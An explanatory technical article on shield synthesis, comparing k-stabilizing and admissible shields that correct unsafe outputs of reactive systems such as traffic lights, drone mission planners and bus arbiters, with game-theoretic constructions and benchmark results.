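# Admissible shields: correcting a system's unsafe outputs when quick recovery cannot be guaranteed

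## What a shield does and what k-stabilizing shields guarantee

A shield is a small component, built automatically from a list of safety rules, that monitors a larger system and corrects its outputs. The system, which the papers usually call the design, can be a circuit, a program, or a human operator working through planning software. At every time step, the shield reads the system's input and output. It passes the output on unchanged if it is compatible with the rules and substitutes a different one otherwise. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for digital hardware, including the k-stabilizing shield, which stops interfering within a fixed number k of steps after an error. For many sets of rules, no such k exists. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues first proposed admissible shields in 2016 to address this problem (*Synthesis of Admissible Shields*,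 2019). Where a guarantee is possible, these shields recover within the smallest number of steps that can be guaranteed. Elsewhere, they choose corrections that allow the fastest recovery if the system cooperates.

The more familiar way to make a system safe is to prove it correct before anyone uses it. Model checking exhaustively checks a design against a specification, but it often fails on large designs because they have too many states to examine. Reactive synthesis generates a correct system from a complete specification, but writing that specification can be as hard as building the system. Humphrey and colleagues add that some systems keep changing through machine learning, and others contain proprietary parts whose code only the vendor can inspect. They note that even a fully verified system can suffer a hardware fault or receive a bad command from its operator. Sarwar, Pinisetty and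 colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, make the same case for autonomous vehicles, adding that a system proved correct under its design assumptions may fail once the environment departs from them.

A shield avoids most of this work because it is built from a handful of critical rules, without analyzing the system. The effort of building it therefore depends on the rules, not on how complicated the system is. Bloem and colleagues also suggest that an inspector could certify the shield, or the program that generates shields, instead of the full design. A shield's guarantee covers only the rules that someone has written down. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

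Computer scientists had built run-time enforcers before 2015, mostly for security. Some halt a program when it is about to break a rule, some suppress or insert actions, and some hold actions in a buffer until the execution is known to be safe. None of these suits a reactive system, which must answer every input with an output at every tick of a clock. A traffic light has to show something every second, so an enforcer cannot hold its signal back. A shield can neither add nor remove time steps. It can only change the value of the current output, without knowing any later input or output.

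### The system, the rules and the winning region

The papers model the system as a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on both its current state and its current input. It has a set of states Q with a starting state q₀, a function δ(q, x) that gives the next state after input x, and a function λ(q, x) that gives the output. Its trace is the sequence of its inputs and outputs. The shield is also a Mealy machine. At each step, it takes the system's input and output and sends its own output to the outside world in place of the system's.

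The rules are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Once a finite trace breaks such a rule, no continuation can repair the violation. The rules can therefore be written as an automaton that reads the trace one step at a time and moves between states, some safe and some unsafe. A trace satisfies the specification if the automaton visits only safe states.

To find which outputs are acceptable, one treats this automaton as the board of a game. At each step the environment picks an input, then the system picks an output, and the two choices determine the next state. The system wins if play never reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system has a strategy that wins whatever inputs arrive. It can be much smaller than the set of safe states. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) describe how to compute it by working backwards. The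 algorithm marks the unsafe states, then repeatedly marks every state from which the environment can force a move into a marked one, until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region. The running time is linear in the size of the game graph.

An output is wrong if it takes the trace out of the winning region. A wrong output need not break any rule when it appears, but it leaves the system in a position where some future sequence of inputs would force a violation.

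This is why a shield has to act when play leaves the winning region. In a three-state example by Bloem and colleagues, waiting for an unsafe state would be too late. The automaton stays in state r₀ if the output equals the input, and moves to r₁ if they differ. State r₁ is safe, but from there the next input alone decides whether the automaton enters the unsafe state. A shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it can do nothing once the automaton is in r₁. It must therefore block the step from r₀ to r₁, even though that step violates nothing. Similarly, a car travelling at speed one metre from a wall has not hit anything, but it is too late to brake.

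### Two conditions, and what they leave open

Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017), in *Shield synthesis*, define a shield by two conditions:

- **Correctness.** For every possible system, the system and shield together satisfy the safety specification.
- **No unnecessary deviation.** As long as the system's trace is not wrong, the shield's output equals the system's output.

Because the correctness condition covers every possible system, the shield can be constructed without knowing the system's internals, and it remains valid if an engineer later replaces the system. Correctness alone would be a poor requirement, because a shield at a road junction could meet it by ignoring the controller and showing red in all directions forever. The condition on deviation rules this out and protects everything the controller does well that isn't in the specification, such as keeping traffic moving.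 *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) still uses the same idea, calling a shield minimally interfering when it disables an action if and only if allowing that action would make safety impossible to guarantee.

This definition has a gap. Once a trace has left the winning region, it counts as wrong however well the system behaves afterwards, so the condition on deviation, taken literally, stops applying at the first error. A shield could copy the controller for a year, respond to one wrong output by showing red everywhere permanently, and still satisfy both conditions. Könighofer and colleagues say that a shield should ideally end its deviations as soon as possible, and acknowledge that this "leaves room for interpretation". The kinds of shield differ in how they make this requirement precise.

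### A traffic light with two shields

Their example is a controller for the crossing of two roads, each with a red (r) or green (g) light. The output gr means green for the first road and red for the second. The real controller might take in car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, and be far too complicated to verify. Only two rules are critical:

1. The output gg never occurs.
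2. The lights never change from gr to rg, or from rg to gr, without passing through rr.

The automaton has three safe states, one for each permitted combination of lights, and an error state that any forbidden output leads to. All three safe states belong to the winning region because rr is permitted from each of them. In this example, therefore, an output is wrong exactly when it violates a rule.

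Suppose the controller produces rr, gg, gr, gr, rr. The gg in step 2 is wrong, and a shield may replace it with rg, gr or rr. The table shows the results of two of these choices, with deviations in bold.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | rr | gg | gr | gr | rr |
| Shield A | rr | **rg** | **rr** | gr | rr |
| Shield B | rr | **rr** | gr | gr | rr |

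Shield A turns gg into rg. In the next step the controller outputs gr, which would be allowed after rr. But Shield A's correction left the junction showing rg, and the second rule forbids going straight from rg to gr. Shield A therefore has to insert rr, and its outputs don't match the controller's again until step 4. Shield B turns gg into rr, from which gr is allowed, so it deviates for only one step. Both shields keep both rules throughout and differ only in how long they override the controller.

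A shield that replaced gg with gr, the remaining option, would also have deviated for only one step here, but only by luck. If the controller had continued with rg, that shield would have been stuck as shield A was. The correction rr is better because it works for every continuation. From rr, the shield can copy anything the controller produces next except another gg.

Few specifications offer such a neutral output, and choosing a correction is generally difficult because the shield must do so before what comes next is known. The papers describe this as guessing what the system meant to do. This description assumes that a correct run exists and that some disturbance, such as a transmission error, has replaced a few of its outputs with wrong ones. The system continues as though its original outputs had gone through. If the shield's correction leads to the same state as the original output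 would have, the shield and the system are immediately back in step. If it leads to a different state, later outputs that would have been correct in the original run may be forbidden there, and the shield must then keep deviating.

After an error, the shield of Bloem and colleagues tracks every state that some permitted output would have led to. It counts a later output as a second error only if that output is wrong from every state still being tracked. A stricter rule would count some outputs as errors even though they could be correct. In the example, all three safe states are possible after the gg in step 2, because the correct output could have been rr, rg or gr. The gr in step 3 is not permitted from the state where the second road has green, but it is permitted from the other two. Both of these lead to the state where the first road has green, so only one possible state remains after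 a single step.

### The k-stabilizing shield

After a wrong output, a k-stabilizing shield may deviate from the system's outputs for at most k consecutive steps, including the step of the wrong output itself. This limit must hold for whichever correct run the system was following. The guarantee is adversarial because it does not assume that the system will produce outputs that are easy to reconcile with the correction. Shield B achieves k = 1, but Shield A cannot because it needed two steps.

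In the 2015 version, a counter enforces the limit. It starts at 0, and a wrong output sets it to k. At each later step without an error, it drops by one until it reaches 0. The shield may deviate at a step only if the counter is above 0 after that step's update. With k = 2, an error at step 10 sets the counter to 2, so the shield may correct the output. If no other error follows, the counter drops to 1 at step 11, when the shield may still deviate, and to 0 at step 12, when the shield must copy the system's output again.

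If a second error arrives during this recovery phase while the counter is above 1, the shield enters a fail-safe mode and never leaves it. In that mode it still enforces every safety rule, but nothing limits its deviations, and it may replace correct outputs as freely as wrong ones. In the run just described, another error at step 11 would trigger the mode because the counter is then 2. An error at step 12 would only start a new two-step recovery, because the counter would have fallen to 1. A shield with k = 1 can therefore never enter fail-safe mode, however many errors arrive in a row.

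Bloem and colleagues justify fail-safe mode by assuming that violations are rare, and note that this assumption makes a k-stabilizing shield more likely to exist. The mode seems reasonable for a system with isolated glitches, but much less so for one whose faults come in bursts. Such a system could lose its influence over its own outputs for the rest of the run after two errors in quick succession. The shield would still enforce safety, but it would no longer protect the system's other useful behaviour. Fail-safe mode is not essential to the idea. Bloem and colleagues mention that the counter can be restarted at each new error, Könighofer and colleagues made the mode optional in 2017, and *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error* describes a shield without it.

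The 2015 paper applies a shield with k = 1 to the traffic lights at a junction between a highway and a farm road, with an added rule that both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The researchers added two bugs to a textbook controller. One made the lights switch directly from green on the farm road to green on the highway when the last car left at a particular moment. The other turned only the highway light red in an emergency, which is easy to miss because the farm road's light is red most of the time. In a run of 16 steps, each bug caused one error. The shield turned both lights red in those two steps and copied the controller in the other 14. When the first bug occurred, a shield with k = 2 could instead have kept the farm road green for another step, but it would then have had to deviate from the controller a second time right afterwards.

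The synthesis program searches for the smallest workable k. It first tries to build a shield with k = 1. If no such shield exists, it tries k = 2, and so on until it succeeds or reaches a bound that the user sets. After a run of failures, the next value might succeed, or no finite k might work at all. The extended version of the 2015 paper shows that no finite k works for one specification that a correct system can easily satisfy.

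## What an admissible shield guarantees, and what it leaves to the system

The specification for which no finite k works has two outputs, o₁ and o₂, and requires the system to stay in one of two branches forever. In one branch, o₁ is true and o₂ is false at every step. In the other, o₁ is false at every step and o₂ can take any value. A correct system only has to pick a branch and keep to it. Bloem and colleagues consider a system that opens with both outputs true, which neither branch permits. The shield must correct this output immediately, and the correction commits it to one branch for the rest of the run. (The paper prints one of the two possible corrections as "not o₂", but the rule requires "not o₁".)

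Suppose the shield sends o₁ true and o₂ false. If the system continues with these values, the shield can copy it from the second step on, and the deviation lasts one step. But the system may instead continue with o₁ false. These later outputs are not errors, because they would be correct in a run that began with o₁ false. The shield still cannot copy them, since its own first output requires o₁ to stay true, so a single error forces it to deviate at every step for the rest of the run. Starting with o₁ false fails in the same way if the system continues with o₁ true and o₂ false. Because the shield has to choose before it can tell which branch the system is following, neither choice guarantees recovery within k steps, however large k is.

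This example is artificial, but the problem also seems to arise with practical rules. In 2017, Könighofer and colleagues tested nine combinations of rules for a bus arbiter, the circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. They reported that three of the nine have no k-stabilizing shield. One of the three is doubtful, because Wu, Zeng and Wang had already reported a k-stabilizing shield for a rule set with the same label and number of states in *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error* (2016). Unless the two groups encoded the rules differently, the two results cannot both be right.

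### A drone that falls behind its planner

Humphrey and colleagues met the problem while working on mission planning for drones. In their scenario, the system is a human operator together with planning software. The operator gives commands such as "monitor this location", the planner turns them into a sequence of waypoints, and the shield checks each waypoint before it reaches the drone's autopilot. A tired operator may forget a rule, the planner may ignore one, or a fault may corrupt a waypoint during transmission. The map has 15 waypoints, and the shield enforces six rules:

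1. The drone flies only between directly connected waypoints.
2. It does not stay where communication is unreliable.
3. It leaves a restricted zone within 2 time steps.
4. It does not visit locations on a possible adversary's path more than once in any 3 steps.
5. If a ground sensor reports a possible target, the drone visits a suitable waypoint within 7 steps.
6. If the battery is low, the drone returns to a landing site within 10 steps.

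The operator asks the drone, now at waypoint 3, to monitor waypoint 12, which lies in the restricted zone. The planner sends the drone to 11, then to 12, and then commands it to stay there. Staying would break the third rule, so the shield sends the drone to 15 instead. The planner continues as if the drone were at 12. When the operator next asks for 13, the planner outputs 13 directly, but 13 is not connected to 15, so the shield has to send the drone to 14 first. The table shows two ways the mission could continue, with deviations in bold.

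| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5, if the operator returns to 12 | 5, if the operator stays at 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner's waypoint | 11 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| Shield's waypoint | 11 | 12 | **15** | **14** | **15** | 13 |

If the operator turns back to 12, the drone is again one waypoint short, and the shield sends it back to 15. An operator who kept switching between 12 and 13 could keep the drone out of position forever, so no k-stabilizing shield exists. A real operator has no reason to do this. Once the operator lets the drone loiter at 13, the shield can send it there from 14, and the drone is again where the planner assumes it is. Returning to an earlier waypoint can have the same effect.

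If the operator does not help at step 5, a pause at step 50 will still let the drone catch up. The two-branch system has no such later chance, because its second output permanently determines the outcome.

### The two cases of the definition

An admissible shield always enforces the safety rules. What depends on the system is how long the shield goes on overriding it. Humphrey and colleagues distinguish two cases:

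- **Adversarial case.** If some shield could guarantee recovery from the current error within a fixed number of steps, whatever the system does next, then the admissible shield guarantees recovery within the smallest such number.
- **Collaborative case.** If no shield could guarantee this, the admissible shield chooses a correction from which the system could end the deviation by behaving in a suitable way. Among such corrections, it takes one that makes the fastest possible recovery as short as it can be.

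The shield applies this test separately to each history of inputs and outputs. A k-stabilizing shield needs a single k that covers every possible error, so if even one error has no bound, no such shield exists for the specification. An admissible shield for the same specification still guarantees recovery within a bound after every error that has one, and relies on the system's cooperation only after the others.

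The formal definition of the collaborative case changed between papers. The 2016 version requires that for each wrong output "there exists a correct output" that may have been intended, followed by a correct continuation, for which the shield stops deviating within k steps. The 2017 version, by Könighofer and colleagues, is much stronger. It requires this "for any correct output", though still with only one suitable continuation for each. In the two-branch example, a shield that starts with o₁ true meets the 2016 condition because the same branch may have been intended. It fails the 2017 condition because the other branch may also have been intended, and no correct continuation from that branch ends the deviation. A shield that starts with o₁ false fails for the same reason. Read literally, the 2017 definition leaves this specification with no admissible shield.

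The change in the 2017 definition looks like a slip, and the 2016 wording better describes what these shields do. The explanation directly below the 2017 definition uses the phrase "some correct output", and the synthesis method in both papers only looks for a strategy that succeeds with the system's help. The drone scenario doesn't show the difference between the two wordings, because the drone can catch up with a planner that pauses, whichever waypoint the planner had meant.

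### Admissible strategies

The term "admissible" comes from game theory, where it describes a strategy that no other strategy dominates. Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, used the idea to compare strategies for a player who cannot force a win. Classical theory treats all such strategies as equally good, although the opponent may act randomly or even help. In one of Faella's examples, a player must visit a certain state infinitely often, and the opponent can always prevent the next visit. It is still better to keep trying than to move where the state is unreachable.

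In that work, a play is either won or lost. One strategy dominates another if it wins against every opponent that the other beats, and against at least one more. Faella proved that a strategy is admissible exactly when it wins from every position it reaches where the player can force a win, and keeps a win possible from every position it reaches where the player could win with the opponent's help. The two cases of the shield definition have the same structure. The shield papers cite a later conference paper by Faella, from 2009.

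Humphrey and colleagues adapted domination to measure the speed of recovery. They describe recovery as a Büchi game, a two-player game that the shield wins if play visits a set of accepting states infinitely often. The accepting states are, roughly, those in which the shield has finished recovering. The opponent chooses both the inputs and the system's outputs. For a game state g, an opponent's strategy ρₑ and a shield's strategy ρₛ, the distance dist(g, ρₑ, ρₛ) is the number of steps from g to an accepting state that the play visits infinitely often. The distance is infinite if the play reaches no such state. A strategy ρₛ′ dominates ρₛ if

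- dist(g, ρₑ, ρₛ′) ≤ dist(g, ρₑ, ρₛ) for every g and every ρₑ, and
- dist(g, ρₑ, ρₛ′) < dist(g, ρₑ, ρₛ) for at least one g and one ρₑ.

If a shield counts the steps to recovery, it could follow an admissible strategy and still give up a guaranteed recovery. Suppose that one correction always leads to recovery in five steps, and another leads to recovery in one step if the system cooperates but never if it does not. If only recovery matters, the five-step correction dominates because it always succeeds. If the number of steps also matters, neither dominates, because the risky correction is faster when the system cooperates.

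In *Beyond Winning Strategies*, Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024) studied this effect in games where a player tries to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. In one example, a robot arm has to grasp a bin that a person nearby may move. They proved that admissible strategies always exist in such games but can be too optimistic, giving up a certain win for a lower-cost one that depends on the other player. They therefore proposed a narrower class, "admissible winning" strategies, which must also guarantee reaching the goal wherever that is possible. The definition of an admissible shield contains a similar safeguard, because the collaborative case applies only when no guarantee exists. The guarantee therefore comes from putting the adversarial case first, and domination by distance alone would not ensure it.

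### Errors that arrive during recovery

The second improvement that Humphrey and colleagues claim over k-stabilizing shields is that an admissible shield tolerates errors at any frequency and keeps trying to return control to the system. The original k-stabilizing shield has a fail-safe mode instead. If a new output is wrong from every state the system might be in, the admissible shield finds all the states a correct output could have led to from any of those states, and continues from that larger set.

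Bloem and colleagues had already suggested this improvement in 2015, with the variation that restarts the counter at each new error.

In 2016, the year admissible shields appeared, Wu, Zeng and Wang introduced the burst-error shield, which is designed to handle repeated errors. In their example, a system gives wrong outputs in two consecutive steps and correct outputs in the next four. A 2-stabilizing shield enters fail-safe mode at the second error and sends the same output throughout the four steps in which the system is correct. The burst-error shield corrects the two wrong outputs and copies all four correct ones. When several corrections are safe, it chooses one that changes the fewest output bits in the current step.

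Burst-error shields do not help with the two-branch problem, however, because the game used to build them counts any deviation from a correct output as a loss for the shield, and the two-branch rules can force such deviations forever. Changing the fewest bits does not determine which branch to choose either, because the system's first output has both bits true and the shield can reach either branch by changing one bit.

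By 2017, Könighofer and colleagues had redefined k-stabilizing shields to allow any number of wrong outputs, so the two main kinds of shield no longer differed in this respect. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) still lists tolerance of errors during recovery as an advance of admissible shields. Only the other advance, a rule for choosing a correction when no correction guarantees recovery, distinguishes them from k-stabilizing shields.

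### The best future and the likely one

That rule is optimistic because, in the collaborative case, the shield ranks corrections by the fastest recovery the system could bring about, regardless of how likely that recovery is. Suppose one correction allows recovery in two steps, but only if the operator sends one particular waypoint out of ten, while another allows recovery in three steps for nine of the ten. If neither guarantees recovery, an admissible shield chooses the first because the definition requires the shortest possible recovery. Domination alone would not require this choice, since each correction is better in some futures. When two corrections tie on the shortest possible recovery, as the two branches do, the definition allows either.

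Faella preferred admissibility to assuming that the opponent moves at random and maximizing the probability of winning, because admissibility needs no assumption about how the opponent behaves. It also often leaves several strategies undominated, so a designer can choose among them based on a second goal.

A natural second goal for a shield is to deviate as little as possible on average. Pandya and Wakankar (2020), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, built shields that do this over a fixed number of future steps, H, called the horizon. For each output the shield could send, their program computes the expected number of changed output bits over the next H steps, averaged over every possible input sequence of that length, and keeps the outputs with the lowest expected total. With H = 0, the shield minimizes changes only at the current step, as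 a burst-error shield does. The designer can also impose a strict limit on deviations, such as the one that defines a k-stabilizing shield.

Pandya and Wakankar tested the method on a rule that, after a signal arrives, one output must stay on until a second comes on, which must happen within a set time. A k-stabilizing shield with k = 1 and no minimization agreed with the system in 71% of steps in the long run. With minimization, agreement rose to 83% for H = 0 and 86% for H = 10. For a given H, minimization turned every kind of shield they could build for this rule into the same shield. They did not include an admissible shield in the comparison, and k-stabilizing shields exist for this rule, so the experiment does not show which approach works better where recovery cannot be guaranteed.

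The averages also depend on the strong assumption that the system's outputs are random bits, because a shield's inputs include those outputs and the averages weight all input sequences equally. The percentages likewise assume that every variable takes each value with equal probability, independently of the past and of the other variables. Pandya and Wakankar call this assumption "simplistic" but think it gives a useful indication of average performance. It also favours their own method, because they evaluate the shields on the same kind of random behaviour for which they optimized them.

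The two-branch example shows how assuming random outputs can affect the shield's choice. If the shield commits to o₁ false, it can always copy o₂ and has to change o₁ only when the system makes it true. With random outputs, that averages half a bit per step. If it commits to o₁ true and o₂ false, each output is wrong half the time, so it changes an average of one bit per step. The first correction changes one bit in either case. A shield that looks even one step ahead will therefore choose o₁ false, although the definition of admissibility does not favor either branch. This is the right choice if the system's outputs are random. But if the system is meant to keep o₁ true and o₂ false, and does so at every step, the shield will override it forever.

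Better probabilities would make the average more meaningful. An engineer could estimate them for the drone from records of earlier missions, including how often operators pause at a waypoint or turn back. The resulting shield would still enforce every safety rule, whatever system it was attached to, but its choice of corrections would suit one group of operators and one planner. If either changed, the engineer might have to estimate the probabilities again. An admissible shield needs no such data because its corrections don't depend on how likely the system is to cooperate.

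## How an admissible shield is computed, and at what cost

An engineer supplies only the safety rules, each written as an automaton. Humphrey and colleagues' program combines these into a single safety automaton with state set Q, then builds the admissible shield in five steps.

| Step | Starts from | Produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Violation monitor | The safety automaton | An automaton that tracks every state the system may have meant to reach |
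| 2. Deviation monitor | The possible outputs | A two-state automaton that records whether the shield just copied the system |
| 3. Safety game | Both monitors and the safety automaton | All the moves that keep the rules and avoid unnecessary deviation |
| 4. Büchi game | The safety game, cut down to those moves | A game that the shield wins if its recovery phases keep ending |
| 5. Admissible strategy | The Büchi game | The shield |

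### Tracking what the system meant to do

The violation monitor tracks the set of states the system may be in. After an error, correct outputs can narrow this set and further errors can widen it.

In the traffic-light example, let F stand for green on the first road, S for green on the second, and N for red on both. The monitor behaves as follows if the system sends gg twice and then rr:

| System's output | States tracked afterwards |
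| --- | --- |
| (start) | F |
| gg | F, N |
| gg | F, N, S |
| rr | N |

From F, the system could correctly have sent gr or rr, so the first gg leaves F and N. The second gg adds S, because the system could have moved there from N. All three states permit rr, which leads to N. (Könighofer and colleagues print F as the last state, apparently a misprint, since rr means that both roads have red.)

Here one correct output always resolves the uncertainty about the current state, but under other rules the uncertainty can last. Humphrey and colleagues give an automaton with three states in a circle. When both of its outputs are on, it moves to the next state. When both are off, it may stay where it is, but only in the first state. After an error in the first state, the monitor tracks the first and second states as candidates. If the system then keeps both outputs on, the two candidates move round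 the circle together and the monitor cannot determine which one is right.

The monitor also has a flag, d, that marks the recovery phase. An error switches the flag on, and the shield switches it off through an extra output, z. The 2016 version instead uses a counter with the values 0, 1 and 2. An error sets it to 2, the shield's signal lowers it to 1, and the next correct output lowers it to 0.

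### From safety to quick recovery

The deviation monitor has two states. It is in t₀ if the shield's last output matched the system's and in t₁ if it did not.

A state of the safety game combines the states of both monitors with q, the state that the safety automaton has reached under the shield's own outputs. The game therefore applies the rules twice, to what the system may have meant and to what the outside world received. At each step, the opponent chooses the system's input and output, and the shield answers with an output of its own. In the 2017 version, a game state is safe if it meets two conditions:

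- q lies in the winning region of the safety rules.
- If the flag is off, the deviation monitor is in t₀.

These are the correctness and deviation conditions from the definition of a shield. The program solves the game and keeps the most permissive strategy, which allows every output after which the shield can still win. A shield gains nothing by switching the flag off too early, because if it is still out of step with the system, a correct output might force it to deviate while the flag is off, and it would then lose the game.

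After a gg in state F, the strategy still allows two safe corrections, gr and rr. The safety game does not favor the one with the shorter recovery, so the program builds a Büchi game from the same states and the permitted moves. Its accepting states are those with the flag off, where no recovery is in progress, and the shield wins if the play reaches such states infinitely often.

Winning the Büchi game does not by itself limit how long each recovery takes. As Bloem and colleagues point out in the extended version of their 2015 paper, a shield could take 2 steps to recover the first time, 4 the second, 8 the third, and so on, and still win. But it would need unlimited memory, and any Büchi game that can be won can be won by a memoryless strategy, which chooses each move from the current game state alone. On a finite game graph, such a strategy has a longest possible recovery. The shield can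 therefore win exactly when some finite k works, so solving the game settles the question that searching through k = 1, 2, 3 and so on leaves open.

To solve the game, the program computes attractors. The i-th attractor contains all the states from which the shield can force a visit to an accepting state within i steps. The program starts from the accepting states and, in each round, adds the states from which the shield can always move into the current set. A state's attractor number is the round in which it is added, which is also the smallest number of steps within which the shield can guarantee recovery from that state.

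In the traffic-light example, the attractor number is 1 if the shield corrects gg to rr, and 2 if it corrects gg to gr, because the system may continue with rg. A strategy that follows the attractor numbers therefore chooses rr.

These numbers make sense only if the system stops making errors. Könighofer and colleagues define recovery by counting from the latest wrong output, but the game they print for the case without a fail-safe mode does not count this way. In that game, every error switches the flag on again, so a system that sent gg forever would keep the flag on, and the shield could not win from any state of the traffic-light game. To match the definition, the game must not penalize the shield for time when the system is still making errors.

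### The admissible strategy

A program building a k-stabilizing shield needs a strategy that wins from the start of the game. For an admissible shield, it also has to choose moves in states where the shield cannot force a win. Both shield papers take the procedure from Faella:

1. Find all the states from which the shield can force a win, together with a winning strategy.
2. In those states, delete every shield move that does not belong to this strategy.
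3. Solve the remaining game as if the shield also chose the system's inputs and outputs.

Deleting the other moves stops the last calculation from giving up a guaranteed recovery for a faster one that depends on the system's help. Where recovery cannot be guaranteed, the calculation no longer has an opponent, so solving the game means finding the shortest path to the end of recovery. The attractor number is now the fewest steps in which recovery could end if the system helped. The shield does not need to know in advance whether the system will help. In Faella's games, the position after the opponent's move is a separate state, so the strategy also specifies a response to unhelpful moves.

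Faella proved that this procedure gives an admissible strategy for Büchi games, with the same asymptotic complexity as finding a winning one. But his proof concerns only winning and losing, whereas a shield should also recover quickly. Humphrey and colleagues say that winning strategies for Büchi games are "subgame optimal", meaning that they end recovery as soon as possible from every state. This is true of strategies that follow the attractor numbers, but not of every winning strategy. For example, correcting gg to gr also leads to a win, but one step later than necessary. Whether the shield recovers as fast as possible therefore depends on how the program solves the game. The standard algorithm does compute the attractors needed for fastest recovery.

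### The worst-case running time

Humphrey and colleagues state that the synthesis takes O(2^|Q|) time, where |Q| is the number of states in the safety automaton, but their proof supports only a weaker bound. In the proof, the Büchi game has at most m = (2·2^|Q| + |Q|)·2·|Q| states and n = m² edges, and the algorithm they cite solves it in O(m·n) time. The product is m³, which grows like |Q|³·2^(3|Q|), or 2^O(|Q|) in looser notation. For 10 states, 2^|Q| is about a thousand, but 2^(3|Q|) is about a billion. The 2017 paper gives |Q|³·2^|Q|, which cubes |Q| but not the exponential.

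Even the corrected bound is a poor guide to typical running times. The exponential comes from the number of sets of states that the violation monitor might track, and most of these may never occur. Running time depends less on the number of states in the specification than on how many remain possible after an error. One of the drone specifications has 115 states, so there are more than 10³⁴ possible sets, yet the program built a shield for it in under 12 minutes.

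### Results for the drone

Humphrey and colleagues ran their Python program on a laptop processor with 8 GB of memory. The program stores each state of the violation monitor explicitly and uses binary decision diagrams, a compact representation of logical functions, for the later steps. They tested the 15-waypoint map, a smaller map with 8 of those waypoints, and a 31-waypoint map that essentially adds a second copy of the 15-waypoint map. The table shows some of their results, with the rules numbered as in the drone scenario, but includes rule 5 only for the first of the two ground sensors.

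| Waypoints | Rules | States | Fewest steps to recover with help | Time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 1, 4, 5 | 55 | 4 | 17 |
| 15 | 1 | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| 15 | 1 to 4 | 23 | 5 | 28 |
| 15 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 100 | 6 | 307 |
| 15 | 1, 6 | 115 | 7 | 690 |
| 31 | 1 | 32 | 6 | 122 |
| 31 | 1 to 4 | 38 | 6 | 238 |

Across all runs, synthesis took 0.52 to 17 seconds for 8 waypoints, 12 to 690 seconds for 15, and 122 to 238 seconds for 31. The maximum is lower for 31 waypoints than for 15 only because the tests on the largest map left out the sensor and battery rules. For rules 1 to 4, going from 15 to 31 waypoints raised the time from 28 to 238 seconds. Rules with long deadlines slow synthesis because the automaton has to count the remaining steps. Adding the battery rule to rule 1 raised the number of states on the 15-waypoint map from 16 to 115, and the time from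 12 to 690 seconds. No run combined all six rules, so the time needed to synthesize a shield for the whole scenario is unknown.

The number of steps to recover was between 3 and 7 in every run. The program calculates this number from the game, assuming that the operator and planner do whatever brings recovery soonest. It was not measured on flown missions, and it doesn't show how often operators help or how long recovery takes when they don't. The shortest recovery differs from state to state, but Humphrey and colleagues give one figure for each specification, presumably the one for the least favourable state.

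### Results for the bus arbiter

The bus-arbiter tests allow a more direct comparison with k-stabilizing shields. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues searched for k-stabilizing shields for nine combinations of rules from the arbiter's specification. For three of these combinations, they stopped the search after 3,600 seconds without a result. In 2017, Könighofer and colleagues reported that these three have no k-stabilizing shield and built admissible shields for them instead, using the same type of machine.

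| Rules | States | Admissible shield with fail-safe mode (s) | Admissible shield without it (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 45 | 66 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 98 | 129 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 432 | 786 |

If they are right, more time would not have helped the 2015 program, because what it was searching for does not exist. The doubtful case is the first combination, for which Wu, Zeng and Wang had reported a k-stabilizing shield. Pandya and Wakankar reproduce the figures for that shield, which has 101 states and took 3,992.9 seconds to build. That is only slightly longer than the 2015 time limit, so the earlier search may have stopped too soon in this case, although the hardware is unknown.

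For the other six combinations, recovery can be guaranteed and the two kinds of shield give the same results. Synthesis took 0.1 to 242 seconds with a fail-safe mode and 0.1 to 325 seconds without one. Könighofer and colleagues concluded that the time saved did not justify losing the ability to recover from frequent errors.

The recovery times in the same table are harder to interpret. For rules 1, 2 and 3 together, the smallest k is 1 with a fail-safe mode and 5 without. But a shield with k = 1 never enters fail-safe mode, so it should work equally well without that mode. The two columns probably measure recovery differently.

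An admissible shield can also need a larger circuit. Könighofer and colleagues compared the two kinds of shield for a single rule, Guarantee 3, under which no other access may start during a certain four-part data transfer. After optimization, the k-stabilizing shield had 4 latches, each storing one bit, and 77 logic gates, while the admissible shield had 7 latches and 271 gates. The larger circuit does not make recovery faster, because the k-stabilizing shield already achieves k = 1 for this rule.

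The test of Guarantee 3 also shows that k does not measure the full effect of a deviation. In this test, a bug made the arbiter miscount and start a second transfer one step too early. The k-stabilizing shield blocked the start, which took a single deviation. The arbiter continued as if the transfer were under way and started nothing else until it would have finished. The shield left the arbiter's output unchanged for the next three steps, so the single deviation led to the loss of an entire transfer.

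### The price of tolerating frequent errors

Without a fail-safe mode, the monitor has to keep track of what the system's intended behavior may have been through any number of errors. Könighofer and colleagues measured the effect on k-stabilizing shields for ten common types of rule. The largest difference was for pattern 10, which requires that after one signal arrives, a second stay off until a third comes on. With a deadline of 12 steps for the third signal, the shield had 2,901 gates and took 5.4 seconds to build with a fail-safe mode, compared with 49,840 gates and 168 seconds without one.

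Pattern 10 is an extreme case because a single error leaves many states possible. Even with a fail-safe mode, the 2015 shields for this pattern grew from 2,901 to 13,140 gates when the deadline rose from 12 to 16 steps. For pattern 8, which requires one event to follow another, removing the fail-safe mode shrank the circuit from 890 gates to 150 at a deadline of 256 steps.

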